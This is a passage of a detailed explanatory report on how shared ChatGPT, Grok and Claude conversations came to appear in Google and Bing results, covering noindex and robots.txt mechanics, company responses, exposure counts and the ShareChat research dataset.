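According to most accounts, Google could list a chat only if its user had ticked the box. Stuckey, Engadget and Fast Company all described the feature this way, and TechNadu's *OpenAI ChatGPT Privacy Breach Exposes User Chats via 'Make Link Discoverable' Setting* quotes a statement to the same effect. These accounts describe how OpenAI designed the feature, but they don't show that it worked as designed for every page.

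App Developer Magazine claims that search engines could still index a link with the box unticked if someone posted it on social media or a website. Whether this is right depends on whether OpenAI kept a noindex instruction on those pages. If it did, Google would have left them out. If OpenAI had removed the instruction from all share pages in 2025 and only avoided publicising the unticked ones, a link on a public forum would have been enough to get a chat listed.

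Growtika observed that OpenAI added noindex tags after the news broke, which fits both possibilities. OpenAI may have added them only to the ticked pages, which could not have had them before, or to every share page because none had them. Growtika doesn't describe the code of an unticked page before the withdrawal.

Search results can't answer the question either, because a site: search shows that a page is in the index but not what its user chose in the dialog. The same is true of the more than 100,000 shared chats that the Internet Archive had saved, according to Growtika. A chat first shared before April 2025 would be suspicious because the checkbox apparently didn't exist then, but its user could have reopened the dialog later and ticked the box.

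The articles that said pressing Share was enough to make a chat discoverable aren't strong evidence of a fault either. One writer had never opened the dialog, and the others may have missed the checkbox. OpenAI also may not have shown it to everyone, since software companies often test features on some users first.

During those three months, anyone could have tested the box by creating two links, ticking it for only one, and comparing the code of the two pages. The best evidence now would be OpenAI's own records, or an archived page from that period whose user is sure they left the box unticked. Without either, it is reasonable to believe that the box was ticked for most of the listed chats, because OpenAI said so publicly when any user with an unticked chat on Google could have contradicted it, but there is no good basis for saying it was ticked for all of them.

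### Sharing and search engines in 2026

OpenAI's published instructions have not included the checkbox since its withdrawal. After that, *ChatGPT's sharing feature has privacy risks*, an article in Tom's Guide, said that search engines would no longer index shared links. Phone app users had to switch to the browser version to delete a link.

The June 2026 version of OpenAI's FAQ advises users not to share sensitive content but doesn't discuss search engines. OpenAI's newer help page, from August 2026, tells users to review the content and audience before sharing, and to read the whole preview before sending the link.

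This advice is sound, but users have to infer from it that an audience could include people using Google. After the withdrawal, the noindex tag, which ordinary users never see, kept ChatGPT's share pages out of search results. Until late April 2025, OpenAI's help page stated that search engines did not index users' shared links, but the June 2026 FAQ does not include this assurance.

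## Grok's share links, published without a warning

In August 2025, pressing Grok's share button created a page that search engines could list. Grok had no equivalent of ChatGPT's checkbox, and xAI gave no notice next to the button that the page could be listed. Forbes first reported this on 20 August, 20 days after OpenAI withdrew its discoverability option.

### What the button did

Sharing a Grok chat takes one step, according to xAI's FAQ. On the website, clicking "Share" in the top right corner or an icon below the conversation creates the link and copies it. In the phone apps, the user taps an icon under the conversation. Nolan points out that some people might use the button to email a chat to themselves, without expecting anyone else to read it.

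According to TechRadar's *Your Grok chats are now appearing in Google search*, the new page had no noindex instruction, so Google could index it like any other web page. It also had no expiry date or access control.

Nolan and PC Gamer's *Despite Grok's claims to the contrary, over 370,000 xAI conversations* both report that xAI also published the links on Grok's website. This may mean only that the pages were online, since every share page is on the chatbot's own site. But it could mean that the site listed the addresses, perhaps in a sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for search engines. Such a list would explain how Google found chats that people had sent only to colleagues. Neither article describes one, and xAI's FAQ doesn't discuss the subject. Anthropic, by contrast, told Nolan in 2026 that it does not give search engines directories or sitemaps of shared Claude chats.

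### Grok and ChatGPT step by step

The table compares Grok's sharing process in August 2025 with ChatGPT's before OpenAI withdrew the checkbox.

| Step | ChatGPT | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| The user presses Share | A notice states that anyone with the URL will be able to view the chat | No disclaimer |
| The service creates the link | After the user presses a second button | Immediately |
| The user decides about search engines | An unticked box, "Make this chat discoverable" | No choice |
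| The user copies the link and does nothing else | The chat stays out of search results by default | Search engines can list the chat |

Grok users couldn't create a share link that was closed to search engines, even if they knew everything Willison thought ChatGPT users had to understand. A careful Grok user was therefore less safe than a ChatGPT user in a hurry. To show a friend a conversation safely, a Grok user had to copy the text or take a screenshot.

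heise online's *Private chats with Grok can be found publicly via Google* explains the difference between the two designs, but concludes that the main problem with both was that people didn't understand their chats would appear on Google. That is a fair description of what users experienced. But ChatGPT users had misread a choice, while Grok users never had one.

In the BBC's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats exposed in Google results*, Carissa Véliz, the Oxford ethicist who had criticised OpenAI over ChatGPT, called it "problematic" that nobody had told Grok users their shared chats would appear in search results. This objection fits Grok better than ChatGPT, whose dialog did mention web searches.

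The lack of a choice probably also explains much of the difference in scale. Forbes reported more than 370,000 Grok chats on Google, a figure best treated as approximate. Nolan later gave a total of almost 100,000 for ChatGPT, which had many more users.

### Musk's post and the earlier signs

Grok users had been warning since at least January 2025 that Google was listing their chats, according to PC Gamer. The warnings attracted little attention until the ChatGPT story created general interest in shared chats.

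On 1 August, the day after OpenAI announced that it would remove its checkbox, Grok's account on X posted that Grok had no such sharing feature. Elon Musk replied "Grok ftw" ("for the win"). eWeek describes the reply as mocking OpenAI, and Nolan describes it as promoting Grok as an alternative to ChatGPT.

The post may have been narrowly correct, because Grok had no option to make a chat discoverable. But every shared chat was already open to search engines. PC Gamer only paraphrases the post, so it isn't clear whether the post meant that Grok had no such option or that it had no share links at all.

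The post is weak evidence of what xAI's staff knew, because the chatbot wrote it and chatbots often get facts about their own products wrong. Musk's reply is better evidence. PC Gamer concluded that he seemed unaware of Grok's share feature. This is plausible, because a chief executive who knew Google was listing Grok chats would have had good reason not to draw attention to the subject.

At about the same time, the investigative website Digital Digging noticed the Grok pages while looking into ChatGPT's. Its article *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) noted that Grok chats were still visible in Google through a site: search for grok.com/share, "but they are quickly removed". The article doesn't explain who was removing them. If it was xAI, the company knew about the problem almost three weeks before Forbes published, and removed the listed pages without fixing the cause. But a site: search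 gives incomplete results, so the pages may only have seemed to disappear.

Any removal was partial or temporary. PC Gamer later saw chats dated 10 August. By the time of the Forbes article, some marketers were discussing how to get Grok chats listed on purpose.

### What Forbes found

Forbes found Grok chats on Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo. Anyone could repeat the Google search, and when the BBC did so the next day, it got nearly 300,000 results.

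People could open spreadsheets and images that users had uploaded to Grok, as well as read their conversations, according to Briefly's *Hundreds of thousands of Grok chats accidentally published*. This made a Grok link riskier than a public Claude link, which leaves out attached files. A user who sent a colleague a link to Grok's summary of a spreadsheet may have published the whole spreadsheet.

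Nolan reports that at least one chat contained a password, and the BBC saw a chat in which a user had asked Grok to create a secure one. A generated password is dangerous only if the user adopted it and a reader can work out which account it opens, but other details in the same conversation could help identify the account.

eWeek names two of the people whose chats Forbes found. Andrew Clifford, a British journalist, had used Grok to draft tweets and said he would be "a bit peeved", but that the chats contained nothing that shouldn't be there. He had since switched to Google's Gemini. Nathan Lambert, the machine-learning researcher who had shared chats with his team, worked at the Allen Institute for AI. He was surprised that Google had indexed them "despite no warnings of it".

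Lambert's account is more informative than Clifford's because he knew far more about AI systems than most Grok users and still didn't expect a link meant for his colleagues to end up on Google. Clifford's mild reaction is understandable, since he had written the tweets for publication. Neither man is likely to be typical of the people the exposure harmed most, because someone who had asked Grok about an illness or a failing marriage would have had little reason to talk to a reporter.

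### xAI's response

xAI did not comment to Forbes, according to heise online, and did not immediately reply to Nolan at Fortune. The BBC asked X for a comment and did not report an answer. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each gave some public account of how their users' chats had reached search engines, but none of the coverage of Grok contains one from xAI.

It is unclear whether xAI left the pages open deliberately. It could easily have been an oversight, because search engines may list any public web page unless its owner takes steps to prevent it. But an oversight is a less convincing explanation after 31 July, when OpenAI's withdrawal was in the news and Musk was posting about it. A company also has some reason to want its pages in search results, because they bring visitors, although there is no evidence that this was xAI's motive.

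Without instructions from xAI, users had to rely on advice from the press. TechRadar sensibly told people to stop sharing anything they wouldn't want to be public, and to ask Google to remove pages they regretted sharing. It also suggested, with less certainty, that people who used Grok through X might get more protection by not letting the company train its models on their posts. This was unlikely to help, because xAI's FAQ covers training and sharing as separate matters, and opting out of training doesn't take down a share page.

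It is also unclear when the Grok results shrank. The BBC's count on 21 August was about 70,000 lower than the one in Forbes, but the difference probably reflects how rough such counts are rather than the start of a clean-up. Tamara (2025), in *Google is indexing shared Grok conversations*, a note for the marketing agency Momentic, reported on the same day that some of the results were "as new as yesterday", so Google was evidently still adding pages around the time the Forbes article came out.

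On 22 August 2025, Nolan still described the chats as publicly available on Google. By July 2026, in an article about Claude, Nolan described Grok's problem as a past event. Neither article states whether xAI took any action, such as adding a noindex instruction or asking search engines to remove the pages.

### Grok's settings and help pages in 2026

The most specific description of Grok's later settings is in *ChatGPT Chats Are Being Indexed by Google* (Kravcenko, 2025), an article on the website of SEOJuice, which sells search-ranking software. According to a table added to the article, by May 2026 some of Grok's share pages had a noindex instruction and others did not, and xAI had changed its approach twice since launch. Kravcenko called Grok the most volatile of the six services in the table and advised readers to check it again every quarter.

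If this is right, whether a shared Grok chat can appear on Google depends on a technical detail that most users would never see. Kravcenko doesn't say which pages lacked the instruction or when the two changes happened.

The table warrants caution. The article dates OpenAI's repair of ChatGPT to 2026, a year late. It also says Copilot restricted sharing through Microsoft accounts, but the IMDEA researchers found in the same month that shared Copilot chats opened without a login. However, the IMDEA study independently supports Kravcenko's claim in the Grok entry that links were public by default in some cases unless the user opted out.

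xAI's FAQ, with its warning that search engines may index links posted on social media, was still online in June 2026. It calls the result of pressing Share a "public share link". Users can revoke a link at grok.com/share-links by clicking "Remove". The FAQ doesn't mention a checkbox or a warning in the share dialog itself, and it refers people who use Grok inside X to X's help centre.

The FAQ is dated 12 May 2025, three months before the Forbes report. If the warning was already there, xAI could argue that it had told users about indexing. Companies often edit help pages without changing the date, so xAI may have added the warning later, but the text does seem old because it still lists speaking with Grok on Android as coming "soon".

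Even if the warning was there in August 2025, it would have been a poor substitute for a notice beside the button, because few people read a help page before sending a link. The wording also suggests that a chat is at risk only if its user posts the link in public, which doesn't match Lambert's experience of sharing chats with his team. The FAQ also states that a link "will be accessible to anyone you choose to share the link with", but anyone who obtains the link can open it.

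The FAQ is unreliable in other respects too. It states that xAI does not share users' data with third parties for marketing or advertising, which is hard to reconcile with the transfers to Meta and TikTok that the IMDEA team recorded.

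## How search engines find shared pages, and why blocking crawlers failed for Claude

Unlike xAI, Anthropic had told crawlers not to fetch its users' shared chats. Google listed hundreds of them anyway in September 2025, and again in July 2026. Google can list an address without opening the page, so blocking crawlers was the wrong way to keep these chats out of search results.

### From a new address to a search result

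A shared chat goes through four steps before a stranger can find it on Google: discovery, fetching, listing and display. In the guide to its search engine, Google groups the first two steps as "crawling".

Google discovers a page by finding its address and adding it to a list of known pages. Google's crawler, Googlebot, may then fetch the page. It also runs the page's scripts in a recent version of Chrome, so it can read text that the scripts load. Googlebot does not fetch any address that robots.txt disallows.

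In the next stage, listing, Google groups the page with any others that have similar content and picks one to represent the group. It doesn't promise to list every page it processes.

When someone types a query, Google displays matching pages from its index. In an ordinary search, a shared chat about a leaking tap competes with plumbers' websites, so few people are likely to see it. A site: search can limit the results to the chatbot's share pages, which removes those competing websites.

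A robots.txt block applies to fetching a page, and noindex applies to listing it in search results. Neither prevents a search engine from discovering the page's address. Google sometimes lists an address it has discovered but never fetched, which is how blocked Claude chats could end up in its results.

### How a crawler learns an unlisted address

Nobody can guess a share link, so a search engine has to find the address somewhere. According to Google's guide, Google finds new addresses mainly through links on pages it already knows and lists of pages that website owners submit. The blogger Nick Heer makes the same distinction in Pixel Envy's *Links to Claude Chats Were Indexed by Google and ‘Bing’*, because he wanted to know whether the chats had reached Google through something users did or something Anthropic did.

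Crawlers can find a link to a shared chat on any public page. If someone posts the link in a Reddit thread, Googlebot can find it the next time it fetches the thread. The person who posts the link may not be the one who created it. Crawlers can't read private messages, and Anthropic told TechCrunch that links sent that way won't be indexed, according to Search Engine Journal.

Website owners usually submit a list of their pages as a sitemap. Microsoft Bing's *Keeping Content Discoverable with Sitemaps in AI Powered Search* advises them to submit a complete sitemap and mention it in their robots.txt file. It also recommends IndexNow, which instantly notifies Bing and other participating search engines when a page is added. These tools help a shop or a newspaper get its pages noticed, but if a chatbot company used them for its share pages, search engines would receive the address of every shared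 chat, including those that users had sent to only one friend.

Addresses can also leak through browsers, logs and link-shortening services, as Tennison warned. Google's guide doesn't mention these as sources of new addresses, and the coverage of the chatbot episodes contains no evidence that they contributed.

It is not known how search engines found shared ChatGPT pages. Ticking the discoverability box allowed search engines to list a chat, but a crawler still needed its address. OpenAI could have put the ticked chats in a sitemap, which would have suited its stated aim of helping people discover useful conversations. Users could also have spread the links, since the dialog had icons for posting them on social media. In his statement for OpenAI, Dane Stuckey explained how users opted in but not how Google found the pages.

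Grok's case gives slightly more reason to suspect a sitemap. Google listed over 600 times as many chats for Grok as for Claude a few weeks later, which a sitemap would help explain. But people can also use Grok inside X, where they can easily post links publicly, and xAI did nothing to keep search engines from listing the pages they found. A copy of Grok's sitemap from August 2025, if a web archive has one, could settle the question.

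Anthropic denied in both years that it gives search engines directories or sitemaps of shared chats. If that is correct, search engines most likely found shared Claude chats through links on public pages.

### The four combinations of robots.txt and noindex

A website can choose whether to block crawlers from a page and whether to include a noindex instruction. The table shows what happens in each case if the search engine obeys both kinds of instruction.

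| robots.txt | noindex | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetching allowed | Absent | The search engine can read the page and list it with its text | Grok in August 2025 |
| Fetching allowed | Present | The crawler reads the instruction and the search engine leaves the page out | ChatGPT after OpenAI withdrew the checkbox |
| Fetching blocked | Absent | The search engine can't read the page but can list its address | Bard after Google's first fix in 2023 |
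| Fetching blocked | Present | The same, because the crawler never sees the instruction | Claude on 27 July 2026 |

Adding noindex to a page has no effect while robots.txt blocks crawlers from it, because they must fetch the page to see the instruction. Google's noindex documentation labels this warning "Important". MDN's *X-Robots-Tag header*, a reference page for web developers, describes the same problem for noindex instructions sent in HTTP headers.

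According to Google, the listing for a blocked page can include public information besides its address, such as the text of links to it from other sites. Microsoft's *How Bing delivers search results* explains that Bing considers the phrases in those links when it judges a page's relevance to a search. If someone posted a link to a Claude chat with the text "our merger plan", a search engine could associate the chat with that phrase without reading the chat.

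Bing's rules are similar to Google's. In its guidelines, as summarised by the search-marketing company Botify, Bing warns that disallowing a page in robots.txt doesn't guarantee that it will stay out of the index, and recommends noindex instead. Frédéric Dubut of Bing, quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Bing* (2019), said that a noindex tag or header, or an error code showing that the page no longer exists, would remove a page from Bing. But Bing's crawler also has to request the page to receive any of these.

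Putting the noindex instruction in robots.txt, where a blocked crawler could still read it, doesn't work on Bing or Google. Dubut said that Bing had never supported it, and Google had planned to end its unofficial support on 1 September 2019.

Martin Splitt of Google advised website owners against blocking crawlers from a page that also has a noindex instruction, according to Search Engine Journal, and recommended using noindex alone. Some search consultants suggest lifting the block until Google has read the noindex instruction and then restoring it. Gary Illyes of Google called this "a silly idea", according to Search Engine Roundtable.

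John Mueller, also of Google, was more relaxed about blocked pages. Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Indexes Blocked Web Pages* reports his answer to a question about meaningless addresses that bots had generated for a website. He said they might turn up in a targeted site: search, but the average user wouldn't see them, "so I wouldn't fuss over it". That advice is reasonable for junk addresses, which lead to nothing worth reading. But people found the Claude chats with a site: search, and every live address in the results opened a full conversation.

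Some of Google's guidance could also lead a hurried engineer to choose the wrong tool. Google's *Robots Refresher* (2025), published six months before the first Claude episode, suggests using robots.txt for large parts of a site and page-level instructions for individual pages if the owner doesn't need to distinguish between blocking crawling and blocking indexing. A chatbot company must make that distinction, because an address alone is enough to expose a chat. Claude's shared chats all have addresses in one part of the site, so an engineer who overlooked this might choose a single robots.txt rule.

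### The first Claude episode, September 2025

Martin (2025) reported in the Forbes article *Hundreds Of Anthropic Chatbot Transcripts Showed Up In Google Search* that Google estimated it had indexed just under 600 Claude conversations. Bing also listed some. The Google results disappeared on 8 September, the day the article came out.

Anthropic's claim that it blocked crawlers appears to be correct. WIRED found that the Wayback Machine's copy of Claude's robots.txt file from that month disallowed the shared chats. The copy doesn't show how long the rule had been there. If Anthropic had added it only recently, Google could have fetched some of the chats before then. But even if the rule had been there from the start, Google could have listed the chats' addresses if it found links to them.

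Martin's article pointed out this weakness of robots.txt, so Anthropic had a public warning more than ten months before the chats appeared in search results again.

### The second episode, July 2026

*Your Shared Claude Chats Were Being Quietly Published on Google*, a SoylentNews repost of an article from the technology site Decrypt, dates the discovery on Reddit to 25 July 2026. Searching for site:claude.ai/share brought up the listings, which Google labelled "No information is available for this page".

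That label is expected for blocked pages, because Google had their addresses but not their text. Anyone who clicked on a result still saw the whole conversation, because robots.txt applies to crawlers, not ordinary browsers.

If all the listings were like this, the block still gave users some protection. A stranger could browse the list and open chats one by one, but couldn't type a person's name into Google and expect to find the chats that mentioned it, unless the name was also in the text of a link to the chat or somewhere else Google could read.

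Google's crawler obeys robots.txt instructions, but an instruction not to fetch a page doesn't stop Google from listing its address. WIRED's explanation of the listings is therefore slightly inaccurate. It reports that Google ignores the robots.txt instruction if another site links to the page and the page has no noindex instruction.

### Conflicting reports about noindex

Journalists disagreed about whether Claude's share pages had a noindex instruction. WIRED reviewed a sample of the exposed chats and found no noindex tag, even after the results had disappeared from Google. The Decoder also reported in *Shared Claude chats were reportedly showing up in search engines* that the instruction was apparently missing. But when Matt Southern of Search Engine Journal requested a live share page on 27 July, the response included the header "x-robots-tag: none", which Google treats as noindex plus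 nofollow.

These findings are compatible if WIRED looked only at the pages' code. A header doesn't appear there, so a reporter who searched a chat's source for "noindex" would have found nothing. Even a search of the headers for that word would have missed an instruction written as "none". WIRED mentions that Google accepts a header instead of a tag, but reports only that the tag was missing.

A change between the two checks is a less convincing explanation. According to Search Engine Journal, Daniel Glover, an independent IT consultant, reported the header behind the robots.txt block on Sunday 26 July. WIRED's article, published after that weekend, still described the tag as missing.

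Southern also sent a request that identified itself as Googlebot and got the same header. This makes it less likely that Anthropic was sending search engines something different, but doesn't rule it out, because a server can recognise the real Googlebot by its internet address.

It isn't clear when Anthropic added the header. Decrypt wrote that Google began removing the results by 26 July, after Anthropic had updated its configuration and added noindex tags. This is consistent with Anthropic adding the header that weekend, but the reposted text includes no evidence for the claim. Southern couldn't establish whether the header had been there earlier, and Anthropic didn't answer WIRED's question about why the pages had no noindex tag.

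Google couldn't have read the noindex instruction while the block was in place, so it matters less whether Anthropic had added it in 2025 or the day before. Anthropic had to add noindex and also let search engines fetch the pages. Decrypt blamed the exposure on "one missing line of code", but its own explanation of robots.txt shows why that line would not have been enough.

For the same reason, the new header probably didn't clear the results from Google. Search Engine Journal found the crawler block still in place on 27 July, after the chats had reportedly gone. A removal request is a more likely explanation. According to *Ever shared a Claude chat?* (Horne, 2026), Google said that site owners can quickly request the removal of listed addresses. WIRED warned that the chats could reappear in search engines, and Bing still had "about 612 results" for the same search when WIRED published its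 article.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to keep the block. WIRED reports that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all use robots.txt to keep competitors' crawlers away from their chatbots' websites. A noindex instruction doesn't stop a crawler from copying a page, so removing the block entirely would have made it easier for AI companies and archives to collect shared chats.

A robots.txt file can contain separate rules for different crawlers, so Anthropic could have let Googlebot and Bing's crawler fetch the share pages and read the noindex header while continuing to block the others. Claude's file had one set of rules for crawlers in general and none specifically for Googlebot, according to Search Engine Journal.

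### Claude artifacts

Published artifacts have addresses that begin with claude.ai/public/artifacts/, so the rule for shared chats doesn't cover them. Search Engine Journal found that robots.txt didn't mention these addresses. Google could therefore fetch artifacts and store their text.

This made artifacts easier to search than the chats. The Decoder found many artifacts by adding a search term to a `site:` search for claude.ai, so someone looking for documents about a particular company could type its name. On the afternoon of 27 July, Axios could still find artifacts on Google but no longer any chats. In August, the law firm Mishcon de Reya noted in *Think before you link* that a search for the artifact addresses still returned results.

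Search Engine Journal didn't check whether artifact pages had a noindex instruction. The pages Google listed probably lacked one when Google fetched them, since Google would otherwise have left them out. Anthropic might have added the instruction by the time of the August results without Google having seen it yet, because Google says its crawler can take months to revisit a page.

Leaving artifacts open to search engines could have been deliberate, because people publish small websites and apps as artifacts. Futurism (2026) found some that appeared to be meant for the public, but much of the material seemed meant for colleagues or a few other people. Letting creators choose whether search engines could list an artifact would have served both groups, although the ChatGPT checkbox shows that such a setting needs a very clear label.

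### Whether users had posted the links

Anthropic attributed the 2025 listings to users who had posted their links online. But Forbes spoke to a user whose work-related chat appeared in the results and who denied having posted it. The user asked not to be named because of their job.

Google's statements support Anthropic's explanation. Google says a blocked address can get into its index through a link on a public page. It also told Android Authority, where Horne's article appeared, that people might have posted the Claude links on social media or forums. It had explained the Bard listings in the same way.

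The contents of the 2025 results are also partly consistent with Google finding links that users had made public. They included chats in which Anthropic's own staff had asked Claude to make apps, games and a "comedy Anthropic office simulator", the kind of things people often show off online. The total of 600 results is also small for a popular chatbot, as one would expect if only a few users had made their links public. A sitemap of all shared chats might have produced far more results, though Google doesn't list every address it discovers.

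The Forbes user's account doesn't refute the explanation, because someone else could have posted the link. A colleague might have pasted it into a public project page or a forum question without realizing that this would publish the conversation. The user might also have forgotten posting it, or been unwilling to tell a reporter that they had put a work conversation online. Forbes doesn't report whether it searched the web for the link.

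The account counts against the strict version of Anthropic's claim, that users had posted the links to their own chats themselves. In 2026 the company told Axios, more carefully, that chats and artifacts become searchable only after they have been "shared somewhere a search engine can see", which leaves open who shared them. But it also said that links aren't discoverable "unless people choose to share them themselves". This could mean pressing the share button or posting the link in public. The Forbes user had evidently pressed the button but denied posting the link.

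Futurism's findings make the strict version harder to believe. The material it found through Google included company documents marked for internal use only and what looked like a real patient's medical report. Few people would knowingly post links to such things in public. The creators probably didn't post all of the links themselves, though careless recipients could have posted some.

Anthropic could provide better evidence by checking a sample of the listed chats with Google's tools for website owners, which can show a page that linked to a particular address. It could then publish how many of the chats had been posted and where. Outsiders could search for the exact addresses on Reddit, X and the wider web, though deleted posts would be hard to find. Neither Forbes nor WIRED describes trying this. Until someone does, the most reasonable conclusion is that Google found most of the chats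 through public links, and that their owners had posted some of these links but not necessarily all.

### Anthropic's settings since the second episode

In early December 2026, Anthropic said on its help page that it asks search engines not to index shared chats. It said that every shared chat page has a noindex instruction and that it doesn't publish a sitemap of shared chats, but acknowledged that some crawlers may ignore noindex.

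The page explains how links become public more clearly than Anthropic's earlier statements did. It says that a privately sent link won't appear in search results "on its own", but that any recipient can forward or post it. That would apply to someone in the Forbes user's position.

The help page doesn't mention robots.txt. In the most recent published check, by Search Engine Journal on 27 July, that file still blocked crawlers from shared chats. If Anthropic has since lifted the block for search engines, the noindex instruction should keep the chats out of Google and Bing. If it hasn't, a link on a public page could still put a chat's address in the results. According to the help page, search engines drop deleted and noindexed pages when they next crawl them, but a crawler that follows robots.txt won't revisit a blocked page.

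Anyone can check the current rule by opening claude.ai's robots.txt file and looking for the /share/ entry. The help page's promise of a noindex instruction covers shared chats but doesn't mention published artifacts.

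## How many conversations were exposed and what they contained

Published totals for the exposed chats range from about 200 to more than 370,000. Some people counted pages in Google's results, while others counted files a researcher had downloaded or copies in a web archive. None of the totals measures how many people were affected or how many chats strangers read.

### The published counts

Fast Company's search in July 2025 returned nearly 4,500 ChatGPT conversations, and the magazine said there were probably more. Within a week, 404 Media's *Nearly 100,000 ChatGPT Conversations Were Searchable on Google* described a set more than 20 times as large, which a researcher had scraped, or downloaded with a program. OpenAI did not dispute the number, according to Slashdot, a technology site that reposted part of the article.

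404 Media then looked at the Internet Archive in *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable*. The best-known Grok figure comes from Martin's *Elon Musk’s xAI Published Hundreds Of Thousands Of Grok Chatbot Conversations* (2025), the Forbes article that broke the Grok story. TechSpot's *Hundreds of shared Claude chats* gave a minimum count for Claude's second episode.

| Count | Chatbot and date | Source | Method | What it measures |
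|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly 4,500 | ChatGPT, July 2025 | Fast Company | Google site: search | Chats in Google's results |
| Nearly 50,000 | ChatGPT, August 2025 | Digital Digging | Not explained in the article | Chats removed from Google |
| Nearly 100,000 | ChatGPT, August 2025 | 404 Media | A researcher's download | Chats reported as indexed by Google |
| 110,000 | ChatGPT, August 2025 | Digital Digging | Search of the Wayback Machine | Archived chats |
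| More than 130,000 | Several chatbots, August 2025 | 404 Media | A researcher's search of the Internet Archive | Archived chats |
| More than 370,000 | Grok, 20 August 2025 | Martin | Google's estimate | Chats in Google's index |
| Nearly 300,000 | Grok, 21 August 2025 | BBC | Google search | Chats in Google's index |
| At least 200 | Claude, July 2026 | TechSpot | Chats seen on more than two dozen pages of results | Chats in search results |

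Google's result count for a site: search is an estimate, which can change from one search to the next, as the two Grok figures show. Counting the results page by page, as in the Claude case, gives a more reliable number, but only a minimum.

The ChatGPT figures of 50,000 and 100,000 are harder to reconcile. Google may have removed only half of the listed chats by the time Digital Digging wrote its article, or the downloaded set may have included chats no longer in the index. The 100,000 figure is also close to the number of ChatGPT chats in the Wayback Machine, so the two sets may overlap heavily.

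At least three later analyses drew on that archive. Yan, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SHARECHAT*, gathered 102,740 ChatGPT conversations, along with chats from four other services. Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Confessions*, started with 102,683 ChatGPT links from web archives and search engines. The Washington Post's *We analyzed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations. Here’s what people really use it for* (2025) began with 93,268 downloads from a list compiled by Henk van Ess, who runs Digital Digging. Adding these totals would count many chats two or three times.

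The ChatGPT conversations in ShareChat go back to May 2023, so they do not correspond to the chats whose users ticked ChatGPT's discoverability box in 2025.

### Shared, indexed, archived and read

News reports often mixed up these categories. The Irish Times' *Thousands of ChatGPT conversations accessible online despite efforts to erase them* (2025) stated that more than 100,000 chats were still accessible "through internet searches", and credited Digital Digging. But Digital Digging had counted copies in the Wayback Machine and explained that Google could no longer see them. Readers could easily have concluded that OpenAI had failed to clear the chats from Google's results.

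The number of shared chats should be the largest of the four quantities, because a chat normally needs a share link before a search engine can list it or an archive can copy it. Each company could look up its own total, but none has published one. Without these totals, it is impossible to say what proportion of shared chats became searchable or how likely any one user was to be affected.

Google and Microsoft know how many chats their search engines indexed. Outsiders have only the estimates and partial lists described above.

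Archived chats are the easiest to count because researchers can search the Wayback Machine for all saved addresses that start with a given prefix. But not every address leads to a readable chat. Mollaeefar and colleagues had 123,961 links to chats from ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot but could collect only 102,627 conversations, because some links had stopped working and some downloads failed.

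The size of an archive is a poor measure of the size of a search index. ShareChat has 14,415 Grok conversations, about 4% of Google's estimate of the number indexed two months before the collection ended. For ChatGPT, the number of archived conversations is about equal to the number reportedly indexed.

Nobody has measured how many of the chats strangers read. TechSpot reports that people had saved and circulated many of the Claude conversations before they disappeared from search results, so strangers evidently read some of them. Most of the others may have had no readers. People also didn't read every chat they downloaded. Mollaeefar's team processed more than 100,000 conversations by computer but read only 200.

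The chatbot companies could produce a better estimate from their server logs, and Google's tools for website owners show how often searchers clicked on a page. Yan and colleagues collected the view counts that Perplexity displays on its public pages, but these counts don't separate views by strangers from views by the people the links were meant for.

The number of people affected is also unknown. ShareChat includes a user count only for Perplexity, where 17,305 conversations came from 4,763 people, or about 3.6 each. If users of other chatbots shared at a similar rate, far fewer users than chats were exposed. But a chat may also contain details about relatives, patients or colleagues who never used the chatbot.

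### ShareChat

Yan and colleagues, at Indiana University, built the ShareChat dataset for research on how people use commercial chatbots. It has 142,808 conversations: 102,740 from ChatGPT, 17,305 from Perplexity, 14,415 from Grok, 7,402 from Gemini and 946 from Claude. They contain 660,293 turns, each made up of a user's message and the chatbot's reply.

The team searched the Wayback Machine for addresses that matched each chatbot's share-link pattern, such as chatgpt.com/share/. They had noticed that people often posted these links on X, Reddit and Discord, but monitoring all those sites would have been impractical. An automated browser opened the shared pages and saved their contents. It clicked the button to show Claude's reasoning where that was hidden.

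To protect the users, the researchers ran the text through Presidio, a Microsoft tool that finds and removes names, phone numbers, email addresses, card numbers and similar details. A language model then checked the result and flagged about 5% of the 1.3 million messages as possibly still containing personal data. When the researchers reviewed 50 of the flagged entries by hand, only 3.7% of the warnings proved correct. The review didn't measure how much personal data both tools missed.

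Presidio could recognise names reliably in only 11 languages, so the team left out conversations mostly in other languages, including Arabic and Persian. The team removed about 8% of the messages because of their language or remaining privacy concerns. The headline total of 142,808 conversations appears to be from before this step, since 660,293 turns would amount to about 1.32 million messages and only 1.2 million were left afterwards.

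The conversations were in 95 languages. English accounted for 61.8% of them and Japanese for 18.0%, and no other language reached 3%. The average conversation had 4.62 turns but the median was 2, so a small number of very long chats raised the average.

A language model also sorted users' messages by topic. Its labels matched human judgements for 82 of 100 English test messages. Averaged across the five chatbots, 39.6% of messages were requests for information and 12.4% were requests for technical help. The model couldn't classify another 19.0%. Information requests made up 63.3% of messages on Perplexity, which is designed for searching, and 34.2% on ChatGPT. Claude had the highest share of technical requests, at 17.0%.

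The researchers also measured toxicity, such as insults, threats and obscenity. The table gives the percentage of messages that OpenAI's moderation tool flagged in ShareChat and two older collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat contains chats from people who agreed to be recorded in return for free access to ChatGPT. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains conversations with 25 models, recorded on a single website.

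| Collection | Users' messages | Chatbots' replies |
|---|---|---|
| ShareChat | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 3.08% | 4.12% |
| WildChat | 6.05% | 5.18% |

Yan and colleagues present ShareChat as less toxic than existing collections. It is much less toxic than WildChat, but its users' messages were about as toxic as those in LMSYS-Chat-1M. WildChat is also an unusual baseline because, as Mollaeefar and colleagues point out, its free, anonymous access attracted a disproportionate amount of toxic use.

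The result also depends on the tool. Detoxify flagged 4.1% of users' messages in ShareChat as toxic, but only 1.6% of replies. Detoxify and OpenAI's tool each found something toxic in roughly one conversation in ten. OpenAI's tool flagged Grok's replies most often, at 6.3%, and Perplexity's least often, at 1.8%.

A collection with a low toxicity rate can still be unsafe to expose. Neither tool would flag a polite question about an illness, but the person who asked it could have far more to lose from publication than someone who swore at a chatbot.

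### The Washington Post's analysis

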